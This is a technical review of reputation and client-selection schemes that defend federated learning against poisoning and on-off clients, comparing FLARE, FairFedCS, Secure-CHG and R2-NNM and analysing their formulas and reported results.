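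A server can instead give priority to clients it has little information about. Cho and colleagues add up each client's past losses and count its participations, and multiply both totals by a factor γ in every round. While a client is absent, its average loss stays the same but its count shrinks. The client also receives a bonus proportional to 1/√count, which becomes about six times as large after ten missed rounds with their γ of 0.7. VARS-FL's participation term instead rises each time a client trains. *A Multi-Armed Bandit-Based Participant Selection Method for Federated Recommendation Systems* (2025) also combines an uncertainty bonus with an exponentially weighted average of each client's accuracy gains.

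SBRO-FL, the bidding scheme of Fei and colleagues, leaves an absent client's reputation unchanged but halves a client's priority for each of the last five rounds in which it trained. A client that trained in all five keeps 1/32 of its priority, so others soon get a turn. But the client with the lowest reputation score has a priority of zero however long it waits, because the formula subtracts the lowest score from every client's score.

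SBRO-FL trailed random selection at first, while it was assessing clients. Its final accuracy averaged 76.3% over four datasets, close to the 78.2% reached by selecting randomly from only the eight clients with correct labels.

### Fresh measurements and fading records

Garg, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticize bonuses for absence in *Robust Federated Learning Under Real-World Client Churn* because such bonuses often overestimate what idle clients can offer. Their system, FeLiX, has clients run the current model on their own data and report the loss, starting with the clients whose records are oldest. This check can take as little as a twentieth as long as training. A phone may have to be charging to train, but it can run the check unplugged if its battery is above a set level.

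In a test based on a record of real phone use, only 10–22% of clients were available at a time. FeLiX reached 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 1.76 times as fast as the best rival method, even though the rivals had advance information about availability. The checks accounted for 20 of the 163 gigabytes sent. With a larger speech model, the checks used 583 gigabytes. FeLiX also tracks availability and weights late updates differently, so the speed-up isn't due to the checks alone. The checks measure only how much the model could still learn from a client's data, and a dishonest client can report any loss.

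A less demanding option is to let an absent client's reputation drift towards a neutral 0.5. If the distance from 0.5 shrinks by 2% per missed round, after 34 rounds a reputation of 0.1 rises to 0.3 and one of 0.9 falls to 0.7. A beta reputation with counts that fade every round does this automatically. *Hire When You Need to* (2023) uses such fading counts to recruit clients. The disadvantage is that attackers can also recover by waiting.

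The neutral value matters because a score that decays towards zero penalises absence. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, tested a version of the trust score that Shrestha had earlier proposed in theory. An absent client's trust falls by 2% per round towards zero, while newcomers start at 0.60. A client with a trust of 0.8 therefore ranks below a newcomer after 15 missed rounds. If trust determined selection, an absent client would become steadily less likely to return.

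The tests don't show whether this happens, because the server selected clients without regard to trust. The printed formula also recalculates trust from new scores whenever a client takes part, so the earlier decay doesn't affect the client's weight in the model.

### Fairness queues

A queue can guarantee that a waiting client is eventually selected. In *An Efficiency-boosting Client Selection Scheme for Federated Learning with Fairness Guarantee*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2020) give each client a number that rises by a constant amount every round and falls by 1 when the client trains. The server favours clients with high numbers. If it selects four of 40 clients each round and the number rises by 0.1 per round, each client tends towards training in one round out of ten.

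Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Client Selection for Federated Learning*, object that equal turns are unfair to clients that contribute more. Their scheme, FairFedCS, uses a beta reputation and counts a round as good if the client's Shapley value is zero or more. It then picks the clients with the highest

priority = 0.6 · reputation + queue

In the VARS-FL tests, a client's queue grows by 0.1 times the client's reputation in each round the client misses. When the client trains, the queue falls by 1, but never below zero. If half of 40 clients have a reputation of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, each client in the first group trains about every 7 rounds and each client in the second about every 19. No threshold excludes anyone, so a client with a bad record can still get new scores.

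Shi and colleagues tested this on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with random errors in up to 45% of a client's data. In some tests, only three clients had any images of one class. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 runs. The rare-class columns show the tests in which 20% of those three clients' data was noisy. Fairness is Jain's index of participation divided by data quality, averaged over all six settings.

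| Method | Fairness | Fashion-MNIST, similar data | Fashion-MNIST, rare class | CIFAR-10, similar data | CIFAR-10, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.54 | 86.6 | 80.8 | 54.0 | 50.3 |
| Highest reputation only | 0.21 | 85.2 | 78.5 | 47.7 | 41.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.54 | 85.7 | 79.5 | 52.0 | 48.7 |
| RBFF (reputation with a threshold) | 0.48 | 86.6 | 80.4 | 55.8 | 53.4 |
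| FairFedCS | 0.74 | 87.4 | 83.3 | 56.2 | 53.4 |
| FairFedCS with a constant-rate queue | 0.59 | 87.2 | 80.7 | 56.4 | 53.5 |

Always choosing the clients with the highest reputations did worse than choosing at random in all four accuracy columns, which shows how much uncorrected early judgments can reduce accuracy. FairFedCS avoids this, but its accuracy is close to RBFF's except on Fashion-MNIST with a rare class.

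VARS-FL's higher fairness score partly reflects how the fairness index is defined. The index rates a client with clean data ten times as high as one with 45% noise, so a perfect score would require the clean client to train ten times as often. Selecting all clients equally often would score about 0.55, almost exactly what random selection scored.

### Clients with rare data

VARS-FL can undervalue a client with unusual data because it tests each client's model alone. A client whose data contains only one kind of attack may return a model that predicts this attack too often. The model's validation loss then rises and the client gets the minimum score, even if averaging its update with nine others would have improved the shared model.

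In a single run, the results for individual attacks were mixed. With random selection, the model detected fewer than half the cases in eight of the 15 classes, and VARS-FL clearly improved detection in six of these. Detection rose from 39% to 64% for ransomware and from 10% to 23% for fingerprinting, the rarest attack. It stayed at 31% for the second-rarest. Detection of backdoor attacks fell from 90% to 79%, which *VARS-FL* attributes to low scores for clients whose data the model already handled well. Those clients then trained less often, although the model still needed their data to keep handling it well.

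Giving every class equal weight in the validation set didn't improve macro F1. It should have helped clients with rare attacks, since it raised fingerprinting's share of the samples from 0.1% to 6.7%.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, the three clients with the rare class also had images of every other class, so their updates were less unusual than those of a client with only rare data would be. Such a client might get negative Shapley values and wait a long time between turns. Because only the sign of the Shapley value counts, a large contribution from rare data also raises a client's reputation no more than a tiny one from common data.

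Shrestha and Joshi address part of the problem by comparing each update with the median of its round instead of requiring it to improve the model. On MNIST with 50 clients, a fifth of them attackers, their server still rejected 10% of honest updates when data were moderately skewed and 23% when they were severely skewed. In the severe case, weighting updates without rejecting any gave slightly better accuracy. Accuracy was 96.5% with weights based on the current round alone and 96.4% with weights based on the running trust score, so using the client's history did not measurably improve accuracy in that case.

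### How newcomers get in

A new client in VARS-FL has a reputation of zero and waits an average of 31 rounds to be selected at random. One in ten would wait more than 70 rounds. Even a perfect first score raises a client's reputation to only 0.69, so it may wait just as long to be selected again.

FairFedCS gives newcomers a reputation of 0.5. In the example with two groups of clients, a newcomer gets its first turn after about 13 rounds. It then waits about 8 rounds for its next turn if the first went well, or about 22 if it went badly, so one bad score delays a client but doesn't exclude it. A client whose reputation has fallen well below 0.5 could gain by rejoining under a new name, but it would gain nothing by doing so in VARS-FL.

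In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, every client starts at the maximum reputation and the server selects clients at random, weighted by reputation, so newcomers have the same chance as the best clients. But an honest client penalized for sharing a round with an attacker then trains less often, which slows its recovery. With the earlier penalty rate of 0.8 and recovery rate of 1.05, an honest client needs ten successful rounds to recover fully from two bad ones. If a client with full reputation trains in one round out of ten, those ten successes are spread over about 127 rounds of training.

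## FLARE, which lowers a client's weight when its behaviour changes

FLARE, a November 2025 defence against poisoning, uses reputation mainly to decide how much each client's update counts in the shared model. A suspicious client can stay in training with less influence, so the server keeps getting new scores for it, whereas VARS-FL gets no new scores for a client it has stopped picking. According to *FLARE*, the scheme has to handle attackers that behave well for a while and then start attacking, without shutting out honest clients that have a bad connection or unusual data.

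### Three scores for each client

The first of FLARE's three scores measures consistency. It compares a client's update u(t) with ū, the average of the client's own earlier updates:

r₁(t) = 0.7·r₁(t−1) + 0.3·cos(u(t), ū(t−1))

FLARE uses an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.7, which gives a half-life of 1.9 rounds. RFFL compared each client with the majority, whereas FLARE compares it with its own past behaviour. An honest client with unusual data can therefore score well if it behaves consistently, but so can a client that has sent the same harmful update from the start.

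The score falls when a client's behaviour changes, but it can recover even if the new behaviour is harmful. Suppose a client with a score of 1 starts sending the reverse of its usual update. If ū also has a history weight of 0.7, the score falls to 0.40 and then to −0.02. By then ū points in the reversed direction too, so the score climbs back to 0.29, 0.50 and 0.65 while the client keeps sending reversed updates. *FLARE* describes ū in one place as covering only benign updates, which would prevent this recovery, and in another as covering the client's whole history.

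The anomaly score measures how far an update lies from the others in the same round:

d = √Σ (entry − average entry)² / variance of that entry

r₂ = 1 if d ≤ 2.5, otherwise exp(−0.5·(d − 2.5))

The sum runs over all the model's parameters, and each one adds about 1 to d² for a typical client. The MNIST model has 431,000 parameters, so by the formula as written, an honest client has a distance of about 656 and a score of almost zero. Dividing d by √431,000 would fix this but make the test too lenient. With ten clients per round, and variances computed from only those ten updates, a single outlier's distance then can't exceed 3, so it scores at least 0.78. Two attackers sending the same update can't exceed 2, so both score 1.

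The temporal score rewards regular participation and steady response times:

r₃ = 0.7·participation rate + 0.3 / (1 + variance of response times)

The server picks 10 of 100 clients per round. If the participation rate counts rounds in which the server didn't pick the client, the rate averages about 0.1 for honest clients, and their temporal score rarely gets far above 0.37.

The reputation is a weighted average of the three scores. The weights shift every round towards the score that varies most between clients and best separates trusted clients from suspicious ones. If the server detects on-off behaviour, it doubles the importance of the temporal score. But the formula that turns importance into weights gives nearly equal weights when the importance values are small. For example, a score with a variance of 0.05 and a gap of 0.5 between the two groups has an importance of 0.025. Even if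 that is doubled and the other two scores have zero importance, its weight is only 34%, compared with 33% under equal weighting.

### A threshold that moves

FLARE compares each reputation with a threshold that changes during training:

Θ = 0.5 + 0.4·convergence − 0.5·anomaly rate

Convergence is higher when the shared model is changing less, and the anomaly rate is the share of clients in the round that look suspicious. The server leaves out updates from clients whose reputation is below Θ/2 and weights the rest by reputation and amount of data, so FLARE's soft exclusion still has a hard limit. If convergence runs from 0 to 1, the limits are as follows.

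| Stage of training | Suspicious clients | Θ | Cut-off, Θ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Early | 2 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Late | None | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Late | 2 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The threshold rises because honest updates should become more consistent as the model converges. A client whose reputation stays at 0.35 can therefore take part in early rounds and be excluded later. The threshold falls when many clients look suspicious, so that the server doesn't remove too many at once. This protects honest clients from a detector that flags too many clients, but it also makes the server more lenient during a real attack.

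After each round, the algorithm adds 0.05 to the reputation of every client above the cut-off and subtracts 0.15 from all the others, whether or not they trained. When a client next takes part, the server recalculates its reputation from the three scores, so these adjustments affect only which clients get picked. A client below the cut-off keeps losing reputation while it isn't taking part. If the server picks only from clients above the cut-off, that client is never scored again, which is close to RFFL's permanent exclusion.

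### How long a client can misbehave

The effect of memory is easier to see with a plain exponentially weighted average. Suppose good rounds score g, bad rounds score zero, and the exclusion threshold is one third of g. A client with a full reputation has g·λᵏ left after k bad rounds in a row, so it stays above the threshold as long as

k < ln 3 / (−ln λ)

The table also shows how much noise is left in an honest client's reputation, calculated using the formula for averages of independent scores. The last two columns give the share of rounds in which an honest client's reputation is below the threshold, for a typical client, whose scores average 0.6, and for one with unusual data, whose scores average 0.3. Both columns assume g = 0.6, a threshold of 0.2 and normally distributed noise with σ = 0.3.

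| History weight λ | Bad rounds in a row before exclusion | Noise left | Typical client below threshold | Unusual client below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 | 0.16σ | practically never | 2% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.33σ | 0.003% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.73σ | 3.5% | 32% |

A short memory catches the change sooner but wrongly excludes more honest clients. Most of these wrongful exclusions affect clients with unusual data. At λ = 0.8, a typical client is almost never below the threshold, while a client with unusual data is below it in about one round out of six.

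A client can have many more bad rounds if it spreads them out. When the score has a long memory, the client's reputation settles near g times the share of its rounds that are good. The on-off clients in FLARE's tests behave well in 70% of rounds, so a plain average would give them a reputation of about 0.7g, similar to that of honest clients with slightly poor data. Any threshold that removed them would also remove those honest clients.

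Making the steps down larger than the steps up helps with this, as in the reverse auction. If a client's reputation were just the running total of FLARE's steps, 0.05 up and 0.15 down, it would tend to fall once more than a quarter of the client's rounds were bad. With 30% bad rounds, it would fall by only 0.01 per round on average. It would then take 25 rounds to drop from 0.5 to the early cut-off of 0.25, but a client trains only about 20 times in FLARE's tests. An honest client's reputation would fall in the same way if the detector wrongly flagged more than a quarter of its updates.

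### An earlier answer from peer-to-peer networks

File-sharing networks faced on-off behaviour long before federated learning did. In 2005, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard*, added a term for change to the usual mix of current and past scores:

trust = α·current + β·history + γ·(current − history)

In one test, α was 0.2 and β was 0.8, while γ was 0.05 when behaviour improved and 0.2 when it got worse. If a node (a computer in the network) with a perfect history turns bad, its score drops at once from 1 to 0.6, compared with 0.8 without the γ term. If a node with a wholly bad history turns good, its score rises only from 0 to 0.25.

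Srivatsa and colleagues measured the penalty for on-off behaviour as the average amount by which a node's actual behaviour exceeded its trust value. When nodes switched behaviour every ten intervals, the penalties for histories of 5, 10 and 15 intervals were in the ratio 0.63 : 1 : 3.02. The longest history still covered the last bad spell while a node was rebuilding its reputation. With a short history, a node's score recovers as quickly as it falls, but the table above doesn't show the recovery because it stops at the first exclusion. The test with 15 intervals also gave the current score less weight, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of history length.

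They also tried weighting each past interval by 1 divided by its score, which turns the history into a harmonic mean. Nine intervals at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.82 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. This makes it harder for a node to mask bad behaviour with good intervals, but it lowers an honest node's score just as much for one faulty interval.

A long history takes storage, so Srivatsa and colleagues keep recent intervals in detail and summarize older ones in blocks that double in length. Eight numbers then cover about 255 intervals. In a test where nodes misbehaved for 100 intervals at a time, a node regained its reputation within ten intervals when the system remembered only the last ten, but not when it used the summaries. They cite Dellarocas's earlier result that the latest period is enough if all feedback is correct and everyone acts rationally, but they keep the history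 because real feedback contains errors.

### What soft exclusion changes

Soft exclusion starts to reduce an attacker's influence in the first bad round, while a hard threshold leaves it at full influence until the server removes the attacker. The table shows the total influence, in full-weight updates, of a client that turns bad and stays bad. The totals hold if the server updates the reputation before merging and every other client keeps a full reputation.

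| History weight λ | Hard threshold at g/3 | Soft exclusion only | Soft exclusion with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 21 | 19 | 12.5 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Soft exclusion alone hardly reduces the total damage, because the attacker's weight never quite reaches zero. Combining it with a cut-off, as FLARE does, reduces the total damage by about 40% at the two longer memory lengths.

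The harm from misjudging an honest client changes more. At λ = 0.8, a hard threshold excludes the client with unusual data in 16% of rounds, or from the first time its score dips below the threshold if exclusion is permanent. Under soft exclusion, that client takes part in every round, but with half the weight of a typical client. A random dip in its score then removes part of its influence for one round, so the server can use a shorter memory. The disadvantage is that the shared model always underrepresents data that few clients have.

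*OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a decentralized scheme that uses soft exclusion without a cut-off. Reputations start at 0.5, and in theory the merged model approaches an average over honest clients only, provided the system always judges updates correctly. The attackers' remaining influence depends on how far the reputations separate. If 20 attackers have a reputation of 0.3 and 80 honest clients have 0.9, the attackers still hold 7.7% of the total weight, compared with 20% under ordinary averaging.

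Many detectors treat the largest group of similar updates as honest, so they can misjudge clients when a small random sample contains more attackers than honest clients. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples ten, attackers outnumber honest clients in about 15% of rounds. *DROP* (2025) accumulates reputation over rounds so that a few such rounds don't permanently exclude an honest client.

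The reduction in weight can also have a fixed length. In *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, B and V P, 2026), the server monitors the training loss that each client reports. If the loss jumps suddenly or levels off while still high, the server reduces the client's weight until a set number of rounds have passed without either happening again. This stops a client from regaining its influence by behaving well for a single round, and an honest client knows when its penalty will end.

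The evidence for FLARE is thin. In a 20-round test on MNIST with five clients, one of them malicious, its accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for federated averaging. Bhaskar and colleagues say that the attacker altered its reported loss, but federated averaging doesn't use reported losses, so the attacker must also have sent bad updates. A more careful attacker could have sent them with a plausible loss.

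### FLARE's results

*FLARE* reports tests with 100 clients over 200 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The table gives the shared model's accuracy, in percent, with skewed data and 20% malicious clients. In the last two attacks, the malicious clients imitate the statistics of honest updates. ALIE is an established attack. *FLARE* introduces the other, Statistical Mimicry, in which a small harmful drift builds up over many rounds.

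| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 91.7 | 87.5 | 83.7 |
| Random noise | 90.6 | 88.6 | 86.3 |
| Enlarged updates | 91.9 | 89.4 | 85.5 |
| On-off (30% bad rounds) | 92.5 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| ALIE | 86.3 | 29.3 | 22.6 |
| Statistical Mimicry | 82.6 | 71.5 | 51.1 |

FLARE handles on-off clients about as well as it handles cruder attacks, but the ALIE attack ruins the model on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. ALIE updates look normal in every round, so neither the anomaly score nor a longer record of scores detects them.

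*FLARE* compares its method with seven others, including federated averaging, Krum (which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours), trimmed averages and RepuNet, another reputation scheme. It claims to improve robustness by "up to 16%" over baseline approaches, but doesn't name the baseline. It defines robustness as the percentage of rounds in which attackers lower the model's performance by more than 5%, but none of its tables includes this percentage of rounds. The 16% doesn't come from the graphs of detection quality either, which show larger gains of 15–30% over the strongest competing methods.

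*FLARE*'s F1 scores for finding malicious clients are doubtful because they probably measure how well the model classifies images. Under ALIE, the scores are 0.863, 0.293 and 0.226, exactly the accuracies in the table. The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.958 on MNIST when there are no attackers to find.

In FLARE's ablation tests on CIFAR-10 with random-noise attacks, replacing soft exclusion with a hard decision lowered accuracy by 8.7 points when 5% of clients were malicious and by 8.4 points when 30% were. This steady gap suggests that soft exclusion helps mainly by keeping honest clients in training. If it helped mainly by limiting attackers, the gap should grow with their number.

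In *FLARE*, the full system lost 7.1 points of accuracy as the share of attackers rose from 5% to 30%. The versions without soft exclusion and without the moving threshold lost less (6.8 and 6.1 points), though the full system was more accurate than either throughout. These results contradict the paper's claim that the full system loses accuracy most slowly as attackers increase.

Without the asymmetric steps, FLARE did 6.8 points worse under the on-off attack on CIFAR-10 and 4.0 points worse under wrong labels. This fits the steps' purpose, although the drop was almost as large under enlarged updates (6.6 points). The paper doesn't test other history weights, so the results don't show whether 0.7 is a good choice.

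### Adding noise to protect clients

All three of FLARE's scores require the server to tell clients apart, and two also require each client's update. An update can reveal private data, so clients in FLARE shorten their updates to a common length C and add random noise with standard deviation σ·C to every entry. The server then scores the noisy updates.

This works only if there is very little noise. Adding noise to every entry produces a noise vector of length about σ·C·√p, where p is the number of parameters. The CIFAR-10 model has 11.2 million parameters, so at σ = 1 the noise would be over 3,000 times as long as the update, and the cosine between any two noisy updates would be close to zero. Keeping the noise from exceeding the update's length would require a σ of at most 0.0003, which offers almost no formal privacy.

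*FLARE* doesn't state its privacy budget ε, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit is roughly a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means better protection. *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, where clients add noise while they train, reports an ε of at most 14.7 for any single record after 100 rounds. That allows a factor of about 2.4 million, which is a weak guarantee, but users can at least judge it because ε is stated.

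Removing FLARE's noise lowered accuracy in 17 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by as much as 11 points. *FLARE* concludes that privacy and robustness are compatible. But noise normally makes a model less accurate, so the versions with and without it may have differed in some other way.

Clients may also add more noise than the rules require to protect themselves better, even though this harms the model. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing differential privacy in federated learning via long-term contribution incentives*, point out that such a client performs poorly at first, as does an honest client with little data. Their patterns differ over many rounds, so a long record can distinguish them when a single round can't. When such clients took part, the paper's reputation scheme gave accuracy 0.77% to 81.71% higher than existing methods.

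### Scoring clients whose updates are hidden

Secure aggregation protects clients without degrading the model, because the server receives the exact sum of the updates but none of the individual ones. It also makes scores like FLARE's impossible to compute, so the server has to score something else.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* needs only the combined model, because its penalties apply to every client in a failed round. Some clients test the model on their own data, and if the average loss has risen by more than 25%, the server restores the last good version. The experiments used a penalty rate of 0.85 and a recovery rate of 1.2. At these rates, one successful round makes up for a failed one, so honest clients recover quickly, and a client's reputation falls in the long run only if more than 53% of its rounds fail. The test had 12 clients and one attacker, and many more rounds would fail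 with more attackers.

Clients can also do part of the scoring. Each client knows its own update, so it can test the new model without its update and the old model with only its update added. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues average the update's effects in these two tests into a score called Fair-Private. In the earlier example with clients A, B and C, this gives 0.035, 0.035 and 0.030, the same as the Shapley values. But as with leave-one-out, clients can exaggerate their own results.

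Their other score, Everybody-Else, rates each client using only the other clients' reports. With nine clients, its ranking correlated with a Shapley-based ranking at 0.89 to 0.95, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out. Agreement improved in later rounds, rising on CIFAR-10 from 0.78 in round 5 to 0.97 in round 15. This is a reason to give early scores less weight.

Everybody-Else works much better for ranking clients than for setting their pay. If the contributions of nine clients are additive, a client that contributed nothing gets 98% of an equal share, and one that contributed twice the average gets 102%. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score before comparing clients, which makes the differences clearer, and a server that pays by this score would have to do something similar. A client can't raise its own score directly, but it can lower other clients' scores with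 false reports.

### Testing overlapping groups

A server can also learn about individual clients by testing overlapping groups of them. In *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo, 2025), each group uses secure aggregation, so the server sees and tests one combined model per group. If every group containing a certain client does badly, that client is the likely cause.

They extended two earlier methods to many rounds. Quality Inference compares groups of clients. If one group improves the model more than another, its members gain a point and the other group's members lose one. Members of a group that doesn't improve the model also lose a point. FedGT uses the pattern of good and bad groups to infer which clients are probably malicious, much as an error-correcting code is used to locate errors in a message.

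The tests ran 15 clients for 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion images. The table shows F1 scores for detecting five attackers that used wrong labels. The single-round columns give the score from the best round. Cosine similarity also accumulates over rounds, but it needs the individual updates.

| Data | Quality Inference, all rounds | FedGT, all rounds | Cosine, no privacy | Quality Inference, one round | FedGT, one round |
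|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, similar | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, skewed | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| ISIC2019, skewed | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

Both methods improved in all three settings when they accumulated evidence. With skewed data, Quality Inference did better than cosine similarity, although it had no access to individual updates. It also ranked honest clients fairly well by the quality of their labels, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. But on CIFAR-10 with similar data, it needed about seven rounds to detect the attackers reliably, while cosine similarity needed three.

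Every round counts equally in these totals, and the attackers misbehaved throughout. A client that began misbehaving after a long good record would take much longer to stand out. The server could discount old points with a history weight, but it would then have less evidence about each client, and group tests already provide less evidence per round than individual scores do.

Using many rounds also weakens the privacy that the groups provide. Xhemrishi and colleagues found that repeating groups brought no improvement, so the server has to change them from round to round. But late in training, a client's model hardly changes between rounds. If the server sees the sum of the models from clients 1, 2 and 3 in one round and the sum from clients 1 and 2 in the next, the difference is close to client 3's model. How to choose groups that stay informative over many rounds without exposing any client's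 model is still an open problem.

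## Secure-CHG and R2-NNM, which filter each round before updating reputation

FLARE's reputation score combines an assessment of a client's current update with the client's record. Secure-CHG and R2-NNM, both from 2026, separate the two. A filter selects which updates to trust in the current round, and the reputation carries the results into later rounds. A server could also run such a filter without any reputation, so comparing the filter with and without reputation shows how much the history adds.

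### Secure-CHG's filter and score

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) begins with a weakness in filters that look for unusual updates. As training converges, all updates shrink and honest ones become mostly noise, so a small harmful update no longer stands out. In one of the paper's tests, two of ten clients labelled dogs as cats. Multi-Krum, a filter that keeps the updates closest to their neighbours, worked for about 20 rounds, but over the next 30 the attack succeeded 42% of the time.

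Secure-CHG therefore uses a conventional filter only early in training:

1. It removes any client whose update has a negative cosine similarity with the average update.
2. It compares the remaining clients' gradients for the network's last layer, where false labels leave the clearest trace, and scores each client by how well it fits the centre of the group.
3. It averages these scores over rounds with λ = 0.8 and removes the clients in the lowest quarter.

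The filter thus has its own short memory, with a half-life of 3.1 rounds. It also removes about a quarter of the clients even when none are attacking. If two of ten clients are malicious, it must remove at least one honest client in every early round.

The server drops this filter once the loss falls by less than half its recent average improvement, and restores it only if the loss rises by more than 0.1 in a round. One slow round can therefore switch the filter off for the rest of training. From then on, the server relies on a Shapley-type score, which it also applies earlier to clients that pass the filter. Each client reports its training loss, and the server multiplies the client's last-layer gradient by that loss to get a vector x. The value of group S is

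v(S) = ‖x̄‖² − ‖x̄_S − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the average vector of all clients and x̄_S is the group's average. A group is valuable if its average is close to everyone's. The Shapley values of this function have an exact formula, so the server doesn't need to test or retrain any models.

Multiplying by the loss should expose attackers, because a client with false labels still has a high loss after the honest clients' losses have fallen. But an honest client with rare data can also have a high loss. In the earlier example, clients A and B send (2, 0) and client C sends (0, 1). If these are gradients, an empty group is worth zero, and all three clients have the same loss, C gets 11% of the total score, compared with 30% when a group's value was the fall in test loss. C's share drops to 3% if its loss is twice the others', and its score is negative if its loss is three times theirs.

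The server also has to trust the loss that each client reports. Che and colleagues assume that attackers control everything they upload, so an attacker could report a low loss.

### How reputation changes a client's weight

The server compresses the scores with a logarithm, sets weak ones to zero and rescales the rest into contributions c that add up to 1. It then computes

r(t) = 0.9·r(t−1) + 0.1·c(t)

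weight = max(0, c(t) + m·(r(t) − r̄(t)))

where r̄ is the average reputation and m sets how much reputation matters. Finally, it rescales the weights to add up to 1. Che and colleagues give the history weights from their tests but not the value of m.

For a steady client, reputation ends up equal to contribution, so this formula exaggerates differences that the current scores already show. With ten clients and m = 1, a client that always contributes 0.15 gets a weight of 0.20, while one that always contributes 0.05 gets a weight of 0.

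Reputation makes a client's weight respond late to changes in its behaviour. If a client with a reputation of 0.15 suddenly contributes nothing, the formula still gives it weights of 0.035, 0.022 and 0.009 in successive rounds before its weight reaches zero. Taken literally, the formula does this even for a client that the filter has just rejected, although the paper says such clients get zero weight. An attacker could exploit this delay by behaving well at first to build trust, but in this example its total weight over those rounds would be only two thirds of what an average client gets in one round.

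### Secure-CHG's results

The table shows the averages for rounds 21–50 of the test with dogs and cats, in percent. It used CIFAR-10.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on dogs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 60.5 | 19.5 | 47.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 61.1 | 27.6 | 42.0 |
| Secure-CHG's filter only | 61.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| Secure-CHG's score only | 52.6 | 0.0 | 67.3 |
| Secure-CHG | 60.5 | 49.9 | 18.8 |

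Using the score without the filter was worse than no defence, because the attackers earned high scores early on. Adding the score and the reputation to the filter cut the attack's success rate from 33.1% to 18.8%. But Che and colleagues didn't test the filter and score without the reputation, so the improvement could come entirely from the score. They also didn't vary the history weight.

Secure-CHG also helped against a backdoor attack, in which malicious clients teach the model to respond to a hidden trigger, in this case a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. The attack succeeded 9.4% of the time, compared with 23.4% under federated averaging. On images of industrial surface defects, attacks using false labels succeeded 24.9% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the best alternative. On medical images, the attack hardly worked even against federated averaging (9.5%, compared with 8.9% for Secure-CHG).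 The tests did not include clients that build up trust before attacking, the case in which the length of the memory should matter most.

### R2-NNM, which records how often a client passes

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* describes a scheme for projects that strangers can join. Its filter, R2-NNM, first replaces each update with an average of that update and its nearest neighbours. Multi-Krum then keeps 13 of the 20 smoothed updates. Each client's score combines whether the filter accepted its update (1 if so, 0 if not) with a measure of how close the update was to the others. Reputation is the exponentially weighted average of these scores, so it roughly estimates how often the client passes. The server needs no test data.

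Reputation also feeds back into the filter, because neighbours with a better reputation count more in the smoothing. A warm-up introduces this gradually. A setting γ starts at 0 and rises to κ, shifting the smoothing from equal weights towards reputation-based ones. The same setting changes the memory:

λ = 0.95·(1 − γ)

At the recommended κ of 0.5, λ falls from 0.95 to 0.475 during the warm-up, which shortens the half-life from 13.5 rounds to less than one. The printed formula lets γ keep rising afterwards, which would eventually make λ negative, so the software presumably caps γ at κ. The paper uses 0.95 to favour long-term consistency, but most of that memory is gone by the time reputation has its full effect.

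Suppose the filter accepts an honest client in 75% of rounds and an attacker in 60%, and reputation counts only acceptances. At λ = 0.95, the attacker has the higher reputation about 8% of the time. When λ is below 0.5, the ranking depends only on the most recent round in which the filter accepted one client and rejected the other, so the attacker ranks higher a third of the time.

### The slower update between tasks

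After each complete training task, the server updates a second reputation, R, from the client's final reputation within the task, L:

new R = w·R + (1−w)·L

The history weight w is higher if L is at least the average R of all clients and lower if it isn't, so trust builds gradually and falls quickly. The weight also grows with the number of tasks a client has completed, so early tasks largely determine a newcomer's reputation, while an established client's reputation changes more slowly.

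This rule can raise a client's reputation more for worse work, because it compares L with other clients' reputations instead of the client's own. Suppose w is 0.9 for results above the average and 0.5 for results below it, and the average is 0.6. A client with a reputation of 0.2 rises to 0.25 after a task at 0.65, but to 0.38 after a task at 0.55. The experiments track reputation only within single tasks, so they don't show how this update behaves in practice.

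### The same filter with and without history

The experiments used 20 clients, six of them malicious, on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images. Two backdoor attacks ran from round 60 to round 80, and a third attack damaged the model throughout. The experiments also included NNM, the same filter without reputation, so comparing it with R2-NNM shows the effect of history.

The difference between the two versions was very small. Across all 18 combinations of dataset, attack and data split, the shares of malicious updates they caught differed by at most 0.8 percentage points. That largest gap, 96.0% against 95.2%, was a single update, because six attackers sent only 126 updates over 21 rounds. The shares of honest updates they rejected differed by at most 2.1 points, and usually by much less.

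Reputation barely changed the backdoor attack's success rate. The rate was 9.7% with reputation and 9.8% without it when the attack began immediately, and 9.6% for both when it began in round 60. A model with ten classes assigns about a tenth of images to any one class even without a backdoor, so reputation had little room to lower the rate. These results therefore give little support to the paper's claim that reputation suppresses backdoors better when an attack starts later.

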